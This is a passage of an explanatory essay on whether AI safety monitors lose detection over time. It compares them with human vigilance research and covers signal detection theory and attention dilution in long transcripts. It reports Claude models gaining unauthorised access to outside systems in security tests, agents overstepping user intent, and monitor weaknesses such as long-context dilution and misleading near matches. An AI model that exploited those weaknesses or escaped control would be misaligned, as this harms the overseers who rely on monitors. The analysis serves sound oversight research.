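# Do automated AI monitors suffer a vigilance decrement of their own?

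## What AI monitors do and how a watcher is scored

An AI monitor is an automated system that reads what an AI system or its user did and judges whether it was harmful. AI companies run monitors because their models now work for long stretches with little supervision. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files, can take hundreds of actions in one session, and few people will read them all.

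The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Psychologists have studied it in people since Norman Mackworth's clock-watching experiments of the 1940s. An AI monitor's job is similar to a human watchkeeper's because nearly everything it reads is harmless. It is less obvious whether the monitor has a similar weakness, since a program does not get tired or bored, which is part of the reason for using one.

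### Where monitors run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In auto mode, a monitor decides in the user's place. It doesn't check harmless operations, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project folder. It does check shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine, and can block them before they happen. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other apps.

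OpenAI has a close equivalent in its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and has to request approval for anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that grants or refuses those requests. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

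Other monitors review the record afterwards. Anthropic's alignment risk update of April 2026 describes monitors that review its staff's use of its models and flag between 0.3% and 1.2% of the traffic they cover, depending on the monitor. For one of them, a further automated stage discards 95% of the flags. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week by hand. Anthropic extended this coverage to most other internal agent use in summer 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a new real-time monitor on those tests, which blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

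### One monitoring call

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent writes a command that would delete branches from the shared server. Before the command runs, the software assembles a block of text and sends it to a second language model, the monitor.

The text opens with instructions, most of which are a fixed template on how to work out what a command would really do and what the user authorised. The template has slots for local policy on which systems to trust, what to block (more than twenty rules by default) and what to exempt. The transcript follows. A full transcript records a session's messages, tool calls and tool results, and is also called a trajectory when the session is an agent's. Anthropic keeps only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose because a persuasive justification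 could sway the verdict, and the tool results because they could contain hostile text from a web page or file.

The last line of the prompt instructs the monitor to answer only yes or no and to "err on the side of blocking". If the monitor answers no, the command runs. If it answers yes, it gets the same text again with a different last line, which instructs it to reason carefully before deciding, and this second verdict is final. Anthropic gives the branch deletion as a case for blocking because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When a command is blocked, the agent is told why and can try something else. After three blocked commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings a person back in.

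Companies give their monitors different inputs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the exact request it must rule on and a compact transcript, which includes tool outputs and the agent's visible updates but not its hidden reasoning.

Both of these monitors are prompted language models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models. The simplest version computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity at each token, averages these sums over the whole input and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. A score above a set threshold triggers a countermeasure. The probe adds little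 computation because the model produces the internal activity anyway. Developers can also combine the two designs, using the probe to decide cases with clearly high or low scores and a prompted model to decide the uncertain ones in between.

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, roughly three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies by model. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces an answer. For a monitor, that means the instructions, the transcript and whatever it has already written of its reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. The company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, accept up to a million tokens at once. That is about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

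Training also sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and answering a call does not change them. The model doesn't store earlier calls either. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation sends all of it again with each request. A monitor can therefore use information from earlier calls only if that information is in its context. If each transcript gets its own call, the monitor starts the millionth call in the same state as the first.

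### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A yes-or-no watcher can flag a harmful case (a hit) or let it pass (a miss), and it can flag a harmless case (a false alarm) or let it pass (a correct rejection). The hit rate, which machine learning papers usually call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the watcher flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so the two rates have different denominators.

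Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode as a whole on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so its hit rate was 83%. With only 52 cases, one more or one fewer miss changes the hit rate by about two percentage points.

The base rate, which psychologists call prevalence, is the share of all cases that are harmful. It is usually tiny for a monitor, which makes any given flag less likely to be correct. If 10 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% will catch 9 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless actions. Only about one flag in 1,100 will point to a harmful action. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to roughly nine in a million.

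Those rates are realistic. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of an agent overstepping and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved themselves. The base rate in the example may be too high. In the late summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million archived transcripts for cases of its models breaking into outside systems. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which would make a break-in possible but isn't evidence of one, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew of and no others as serious.

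### Sensitivity and threshold

A hit rate alone is a poor measure of a watcher, since a monitor that flags everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory separates how well a watcher can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily it raises the alarm. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, briefly explain the theory and argue that research on human vigilance has relied too heavily on hit rates.

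The theory places every case somewhere on a single scale of evidence. Harmless cases vary in how suspicious they look, so they form a bell curve towards the low end, and harmful cases form another, overlapping bell curve further up. The watcher flags every case above a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases above it. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. The watcher gets better or worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones only when the distance between the curves changes.

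That distance is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. That proportion of the curve lies to the left of the position. Half the curve lies to the left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0; z(84%) is about 1, and z(1%) is about −2.33. For the monitor in the example, a 90% hit rate puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the harmful curve, and a 1% false alarm rate puts it 2.33 above the centre of the harmless one. These distances add up to a d′ of 3.61.

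Now suppose that the same monitor's hit rate later drops to 70%. The false alarms show what kind of decline it is:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 1% | 3.6 |
| Later, threshold raised | 70% | 0.1% | 3.6 |
| Later, sensitivity lost | 70% | 3% | 2.4 |

A monitor whose threshold has risen still separates harmful from harmless as well as before, so lowering the threshold would restore the hits, whereas a monitor that has lost sensitivity can recover them only by accepting more false alarms than before. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that if false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have almost no room to fall, which makes the two kinds of decline hard to tell apart. The formula also assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which may not be true of a language model.

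In a probe the threshold is an explicit number, while in a prompted model it depends partly on the wording of the prompt, as auto mode's two stages illustrate. The quick filter, which is instructed to lean towards blocking, had a hit rate of 93.4% and a false alarm rate of 8.5%. Adding the reasoned second look reduced these to 83% and 0.4%. The formula gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for the full system, so the second look improved discrimination as well as raising the threshold, even though the hit rate fell. These d′ values are approximate because the hits and false alarms come from different sets of cases and the set of harmful ones is small.

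### What "time on task" could mean for a machine

For a person on watch, time on task is the number of hours since the watch began. Three quantities could be the equivalent for an AI monitor.

The transcript a monitor reads in a single call grows as the agent works, unless the software trims it. The call for the agent's three-hundredth action starts fresh, but the monitor has far more to read than it did for the third, and the harmful step may be one line among hundreds of pages.

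Another is the session history, meaning the earlier items and verdicts still in the monitor's context when it judges the next item. It builds up when a developer passes many separate items through one continuing conversation. This setup comes closest to a human watch, because one watcher judges a long run of mostly harmless items and has its own past answers to refer to. A developer can avoid it by sending each item in a new call. Auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, passes on only user messages and tool calls, which leaves out the monitor's earlier verdicts.

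A monitor can also become outdated as months pass. Its weights and instructions stay the same until a developer changes them, while the agents, their tools and attackers' methods keep changing. Researchers call a difference between the cases a monitor was built or tested on and the cases it now receives a distribution shift, and they call a shift that grows over time drift. Clearing the context does not fix drift, which can occur even if every transcript is short and every call starts with an empty context.

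## How human watchkeepers decline

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why trained radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay were missing German submarines. He built an equally monotonous laboratory task. A pointer moved around a blank white face one step every second, and participants had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once. According to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, these double jumps occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements.

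Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then more gradually for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies' book *Workload Transition*. Participants who took the break recovered completely.

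Later experiments found much the same curve. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger when the signal moved, which he attributed to tired eyes. Performance drops sooner on harder tasks. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe one in which people watch a stream of images for any that stays on screen slightly longer than the rest, and detection drops within three minutes. All these curves are group averages, which individuals rarely follow closely.

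Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Some participants watched the clock for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came. Others had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. Feedback on their performance did help participants.

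Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, take these results to mean that an interruption restores performance and that urging people to be attentive does not. But by Shalev's account, the telephone message itself encouraged people to try harder, and the unsuccessful attempt was a briefing in advance. The call may therefore have worked as an interruption, as encouragement or as both. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the fall in detection, which suggests that interruptions can be enough.

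### Sensitivity or threshold?

Norman Mackworth counted hits, which can fall because sensitivity drops or because the threshold for reporting a signal becomes stricter. In 1963 two teams measured these separately and got opposite results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory, using both sights and sounds, found that the threshold became stricter during the watch but sensitivity (d′) did not fall. Hits did not fall in their experiment either, so it showed no decrement of the usual kind. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor used a clock hand that swept round smoothly and occasionally paused for an instant. They found that d′ fell, even in a forced-choice version of the task, where participants have to pick between alternatives and their readiness to say "yes" doesn't matter.

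The experiments differed in pace. Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded about every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory tried a faster pace, with a flash every 3.5 seconds and a judgment on each one, and d′ still held steady. The same year Jane Mackworth varied the rate of the non-signal flashes and found that d′ fell only when they came quickly.

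The event rate is the number of things per minute that the watcher has to check, whether or not they are signals. Raja Parasuraman tested the effects of event rate and memory in 1979. His participants heard sounds 15 or 30 times a minute. In one task they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so everything they needed for the judgment was present at once. In the other they listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell over time in all four combinations, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the memory task at the fast rate. Signals made up the same share of events at both speeds, so their rarity cannot explain the difference.

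In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found sensitivity losses nearly everywhere. The average loss between the first and last periods of a watch was 0.71 on a standardised scale. Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss in slow tasks with no memory comparison, but the average loss in those tasks was 0.91 when the signals were simple sights or sounds, although this figure came from only seven conditions. Twenty years earlier, the signal detection theorist John Swets had reviewed the field and judged a loss of sensitivity unlikely in a typical task. He found a stricter threshold for reporting signals almost everywhere, and where sensitivity (d′) did fall significantly, the drop was about 20%.

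### How a stricter threshold can pass for lost sensitivity

The main objection to the sensitivity findings is that most people on watch raise too few false alarms for a reliable measure of d′.

In the previous section's example, the monitor's threshold rises, so its hit rate drops from 90% to 70% and its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, while its d′ stays at 3.6. If a researcher tests it on only 100 harmless items in each period, there is about a one in three chance that it raises no false alarms in either period. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so researchers often substitute half an event, which here gives a false alarm rate of 0.5% in both periods. The measured d′ then falls from 3.9 to 3.1, even though the monitor's sensitivity has not changed.

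David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek made this objection in 2016 and supported it with an experiment. Participants read a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the remaining words named ordinary objects. For the other group, some of the remaining words were lures, such as the names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Both groups appeared to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted all responses together. But when they compared responses to targets only with responses to lures, the loss disappeared and only the stricter threshold remained.

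Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues disputed the 2016 paper's theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it passed over much of the older literature. The paper's objection also applies only weakly to Jane Mackworth and Taylor's results, because their participants raised plenty of false alarms in most conditions. Changing the statistic does not necessarily help, though. Many recent studies use A′ instead of d′, but in simulations by Jason McCarley and colleagues, A′ fell whenever the threshold moved away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stayed the same. Klein and Feltmate now qualify the small drop in A′ they had reported, from 0.905 to 0.886.

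Lapses of attention can also produce the same false result. Suppose a person has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% while looking, but looks away a fifth of the time and reports nothing then. Their overall hit rate falls to 72% and their false alarm rate to 0.8%. Their d′ therefore falls from 3.6 to 3.0, although they discriminate as well as ever while looking. Lapses could even explain the forced-choice result, since someone who wasn't looking has to guess.

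McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) separated lapses from stricter thresholds and lower sensitivity by plotting detection against signal strength, early and late in a watch. A stricter threshold shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it shallower. Lapses lower its ceiling, because a person who isn't looking misses even the most obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes. When Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger dataset, the evidence pointed to lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

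Two reviews from 2025 differ slightly on whether sensitivity falls during a watch. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that the studies after McCarley and Yamani's found robust evidence only for the stricter threshold and lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but argue that rejecting sensitivity loss in every kind of watch is unwarranted. They want researchers to redo the old classification of tasks with better methods. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people do the image-duration task, and over time their d′ fell and their threshold rose. These results fit either position, because an ordinary d′ cannot separate lapses from poorer discrimination.

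The stricter threshold is therefore the best-supported part of the human decrement, probably followed by lapses. A real loss of discrimination seems most likely in fast tasks that rely on memory, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

### Theories of the decline

Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. According to one family of explanations, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. These theories predict that harder tasks produce steeper declines, that rest helps and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse, and there is evidence for each prediction. Their weakness is that few of them specify the resource. One proposal is glucose in active neurons, with glycogen stored in neighbouring cells as a reserve that the brain uses when the task seems worth it. Hemmerich and colleagues consider it still unproven that either plays a causal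 role.

Other psychologists think performance declines because watching is dull, so attention drifts from the task to the watcher's own thoughts. This predicts that people do worse when they have too little to do, and that variety helps. Studies support both predictions, and people also report more off-task thoughts as a task goes on. Each camp can therefore cite experiments in which changing the difficulty had the effect it expected. Both may be right, one when mental load is high and the other when it is low. One experiment found a marked decline under low and high load and none at an intermediate level, but the result does not always replicate.

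Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in 2015, in which mental capacity stays constant but the mind wanders by default, and the control that keeps it on the task weakens. If so, control should decline along with detection. The evidence for that is thin. One study found a small correlation between the two declines, and another found no decline in control.

Other theories attribute the decline to motivation. According to the opportunity-cost model, people continually compare the task, not necessarily consciously, with other things they could be doing, and put in less effort as the alternatives become more attractive. A reward should then restore performance, since the ability is still there. Rewards do help, but only briefly. Peter Hancock argues that the decline comes from imposing the watch on someone. His view is consistent with evidence that people do better when they control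 the pace, and with one study of mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal, that found no loss of sensitivity over time. But the mammogram result may also reflect the readers' expertise, which laboratory participants lack.

James Deese suggested in 1955 that a watcher keeps a running estimate of how often signals occur and adjusts to it, an idea known as expectancy theory. Participants typically begin with a short practice session in which, as Teichner complained, signals come far more often than in the real test. They therefore start out expecting too many signals and report too many. As the watch goes on, they correct the estimate and report less often, until they make about one report per signal. Angus Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this pattern.

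If expectancy explains the decline, hits and false alarms should fall together while d′ holds steady, and the fall should level off once the watcher's estimate of the signal rate is about right. Both happen in many experiments. The initial expectation also persists, so people trained with frequent signals detect more than people trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test. But expectancy does not easily explain why Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection completely, since a rest gives the watcher no new information about how common signals are.

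Jane Mackworth attributed the decline to habituation, the weakening of the brain's response to a repeated event. This theory predicts that the number of events matters more than the number of minutes, which would explain the effect of event rate. Klein and Feltmate think each of these theories is partly true and that several causes usually operate at once.

Some remedies change the task instead of the watcher's state. In one experiment with sound pulses, turning up the volume halfway through the watch raised detection for the rest of the session. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and those people showed no decline. Stimulants such as caffeine also help.

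### Missing rare targets without a long watch

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, whether or not they are tired. This is called the prevalence effect. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, gave five groups the same 40-minute task. A row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and the participant had to notice when one disc was slightly larger. A larger disc appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the group. Groups with more frequent targets had more hits and more false alarms. The groups differed in their threshold for reporting a target, not in d′, which measures how well they could tell targets from non-targets.

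That pattern means a looser threshold when signals are common and a stricter one when they are rare. Klein and Feltmate seem to have reversed the direction when describing the same experiment. They write that the threshold went from liberal to conservative as signal probability increased, which contradicts both the hits and false alarms they report earlier in the same paragraph and Baddeley and Colquhoun's own summary.

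*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), is the best-known demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background, roughly as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

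Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replied in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that much of this was due to haste. Someone who has pressed "no" dozens of times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. Participants corrected most of the extra misses when they could take back their last answer. Wolfe and colleagues responded the same year with experiments on simulated luggage, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. The effect persisted through several attempts to get people to adopt a better threshold. Short retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback did get people to adopt one, and they kept it even when targets were rare again.

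Radiologists also show the effect in clinical work. For *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

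A stricter threshold for rare targets isn't necessarily a mistake. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the watcher who makes the fewest errors says "yes" only when the evidence is stronger than the odds against a target. In symbols, the evidence must be at least

(1 − p) / p

times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target, where p is the share of cases that are targets. For p = 50% the ratio is 1, and for p = 1% it is 99. A watcher with a d′ of 3 who followed this rule exactly would miss about 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and about 51% at 1%. Wolfe's participants missed 7% and 30%, so if their d′ was about that high, they moved their threshold less than the rule requires. The trouble with the rule is its assumption about costs. Missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, and a good screener should therefore be more willing to say "yes" than the odds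 alone suggest.

Prevalence and time on watch have separate effects, even if expectancy theory connects them. In the experiment by Skinner and colleagues, targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and detection declined over time despite these modest differences. Unlike Baddeley and Colquhoun, they found a higher d′ when targets were more common, so the threshold may not fully explain the effect of prevalence. A watcher who already knows that targets are rare can miss many of them from the first minute and get no worse. A low hit rate is therefore evidence of a vigilance decrement only if the hit rate was higher earlier on.

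### Which causes a machine could share

Some causes of the decline require a body, such as tired eyes, low blood glucose and drowsiness. Research on animals suggests that physiology matters. Stimulants reversed the decline in rats, and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders. Dolphins, which can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours. Evidently, performance does not have to decline over a long watch if the watcher's body can cope.

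Boredom, mind wandering and opportunity cost depend less on the body, but they require a watcher with something else to think about or something it would rather do, and a spam filter has neither. It is harder to say whether a language model has anything comparable, but a monitor that receives one transcript and returns one verdict has little opportunity to switch to another activity.

Expectancy requires only an estimate of how often signals occur and a threshold that depends on it, and a machine can have both. The same is true of the prevalence effect, at least the part that comes from the threshold. Limits on processing don't require fatigue either. Parasuraman's listeners lost sensitivity when they had to compare fast-arriving sounds with a standard in memory, and a machine that must relate one line to another far away in a long input could also reach a limit. A machine could also show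 something like habituation if earlier items change how it responds to later ones.

Most of these machine versions require the earlier items to be in the monitor's context. A thousand harmless transcripts in one continuing conversation could lead a monitor to treat harm as rare. If each transcript gets a new call, the monitor's estimate of how common harm is can depend only on its training, its instructions and that transcript. Those might set its threshold for flagging too high, but they would do so from the first transcript onwards.

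## Three views on whether a machine monitor can decline

Engineers and researchers hold three views on whether an AI monitor can decline. The first is that machines do not tire, so a monitor's performance does not decline. The second is that a language model reads less reliably as its context fills. The third is that the monitor itself does not get worse, but developers use it on material unlike what they trained and tested it on. These views overlap, and Anthropic has published arguments for more than one of them.

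### Machines do not tire

The idea that machines make better monitors than people dates from the early years of vigilance research. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) drew up a research plan for American air traffic control and considered how much of the work to automate. One option was to let machines direct the traffic while a person watched for failures. Citing Mackworth's experiments, Fitts and colleagues objected that people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They added that someone who hasn't been following the traffic can't take over sensibly in an emergency. They recommended instead that "machines should monitor humans". For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

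In the foreword, the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, predicted that some readers would question this low opinion of human monitors. A later text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes having machines monitor people as a once radical idea that is now a cornerstone of system design.

The 1951 report also contains what became known as the Fitts list, eleven statements about what people and the machines of the time each did better. People were ahead in detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, long-term memory, inductive reasoning and judgment. Machines were ahead in speed and power, routine work, deduction and calculation, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. Two of the machines' advantages fit an AI monitor well. Fitts and colleagues noted that machines doing routine work do not become bored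 or inattentive, and a monitor that starts each call with an empty context keeps nothing from the previous case.

Even so, the list supports today's monitors less than it seems to. The machine Fitts and colleagues had in mind enforced a fixed rule about airspace. Auto mode has to decide whether "clean up old branches" authorises deleting them from a shared server. That takes judgment, which the list assigned to people, although Fitts and colleagues admitted they could not foresee what later machines would do. They also thought machines had their own weakness, overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters when, according to informed opinion, human operators would still have put some calls through.

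De Winter and Dodou's *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) defends the list as a general theory of automation, in which designers automate a function when a machine does it better than a person. It also describes critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses.

Developers of coding agents now make a similar comparison to that of Fitts and colleagues. Anthropic calls users' growing inattention to permission requests "approval fatigue", and Trębacz and colleagues list "reviewer fatigue" among the reasons why users approve commands they don't fully understand. Users also avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Users examine other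 kinds of request more closely. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

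This directly compares people who show a decrement with a machine that shows none. But the testers were not risking their own code, and they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so most of their disadvantage existed from the start. Auto mode also reads a trimmed transcript, and a session with about fifty permission requests probably fills only a small part of a modern model's context.

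The theoretical argument for this view does not depend on any experiment. A language model is a mathematical function. For a given context x, it assigns a probability to each possible answer y:

P(y | x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The formula has no term for the time of day, the hours since the monitor started or the number of transcripts it has judged. Two calls with the same input can return different verdicts, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, but the odds of each verdict do not change if the settings are the same.

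Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, describes the human decrement as a matter of attention and physiology with "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". Mao still thought the human findings could supply a useful hypothesis, and tested whether models respond differently to failures when they are rarer.

Anthropic made the same argument when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. The company's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog.

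However, the formula describes the model, and customers use a service built around it. In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs and denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the company's products. That time, the changes did not affect the interface that outside developers use.

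A monitor that ran on the faulty service in August 2025 could have got worse without any change to its weights. Anyone who tracked only its hit rate would have seen a decline, but the cause would not have been fatigue, because the bugs were unrelated to how long the model had been working. The argument from fixed weights therefore holds only if the surrounding software is also fixed. It also requires identical inputs, and a monitor's input gets longer as the agent works.

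### Monitors get worse as their context fills

A language model combines information from different parts of its context through a mechanism called attention, which is only loosely related to attention in people. As the model processes a token, each attention head scores the tokens in the context for relevance. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, then uses them to take a weighted average of the information from those tokens. Since the total is fixed, one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

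To convert the scores, the head raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum for all the tokens. Suppose that one token in a transcript reveals the harmful step, and that it scores 10 points higher than each of n irrelevant tokens. Its share of the weight is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

where e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The share shrinks as the transcript grows:

| Irrelevant tokens (n) | Weight on the relevant token |
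|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 800,000 | 2.7% |

The relevant token stands out just as much in the last row as in the first, but the tiny weights on hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. Tokens that resemble the relevant one take more weight from it, and one that scores only 5 points lower takes as much as about 148 irrelevant tokens.

This example does not describe any real monitor. Real models have many attention heads in each of many layers, which can learn to compensate for dilution. Even in the example, the relevant token would keep its 69% at 800,000 tokens if its lead rose from 10 points to about 14.4, because the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length. Dilution is a reason to expect long inputs to be harder, but the calculation can't show how much harder they are for a well-trained model.

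Anthropic has made a related argument about agents in general. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, every token relates to every other, so the number of relationships grows with the square of the text's length, and a limited "attention budget" has to cover them all. A transcript 80 times as long has 6,400 times as many pairs of tokens. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* adds that models have less experience of connections across long texts because training data usually contain more short sequences than long ones. The company expects a gradual loss of precision rather than a sudden failure.

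The general name for this loss is context rot. *Context Rot* (Chroma, 2025) measured it in 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. In the main task, the model has to find the one sentence in a long text that answers a question. Chroma made the text longer by adding irrelevant material, while keeping the question and the answer sentence the same. In all of its experiments, performance fell as the input grew. It fell faster when the answer sentence was less similar in meaning to the question.

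Performance also fell when the text included a sentence that resembled the answer but did not answer the question. In one test, the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one of the misleading sentences gave advice from a college professor. Four such sentences reduced performance more than one did, and the effect grew as the text got longer. An agent's transcript can contain many such near matches, since a deletion the user asked for looks much like one the user didn't.

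Chroma sells search technology for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are a problem. The models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Chroma also told the models what to find, whereas a monitor often has only a general description of harm, which may make its task harder.

The position of information in a text can matter as well as the text's length. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models retrieved information much less accurately from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end. Chroma tried 11 positions and found no notable difference, so the weakness may depend on the task or the model. If it affects monitors, it will affect some more than others. Auto mode judges the latest command, which is at the end of the transcript, but the user's permission may be anywhere before it. A monitor that reviews finished sessions has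 to find a harmful step wherever it occurs, and most of a long session is in the middle.

The simplest version of the dilution argument assumes that a token that receives less attention contributes less to the answer. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in small models and found little support for it. Average attention to a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than to one 5 positions back, depending on the model, but how quickly attention fell did not predict how well a model could retrieve facts. They also raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help models keep track of context. This had no effect in two models and no net benefit in two others.

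These results don't rule out dilution over long transcripts. The distances were under 100 tokens, and an average over all heads can hide a single head that finds the right token. Extra attention to commas also doesn't imply extra attention to the line that matters.

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, go as far as to define a "Fatigue Index" for language models. They calculate it at every token that the model writes:

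Index = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A, E and D each range from 0 to 1. A rises as the model's last layer gives less attention to the original prompt. E rises when entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, is unusually low or high. D measures how far the model's internal state has moved from its state at the end of the prompt.

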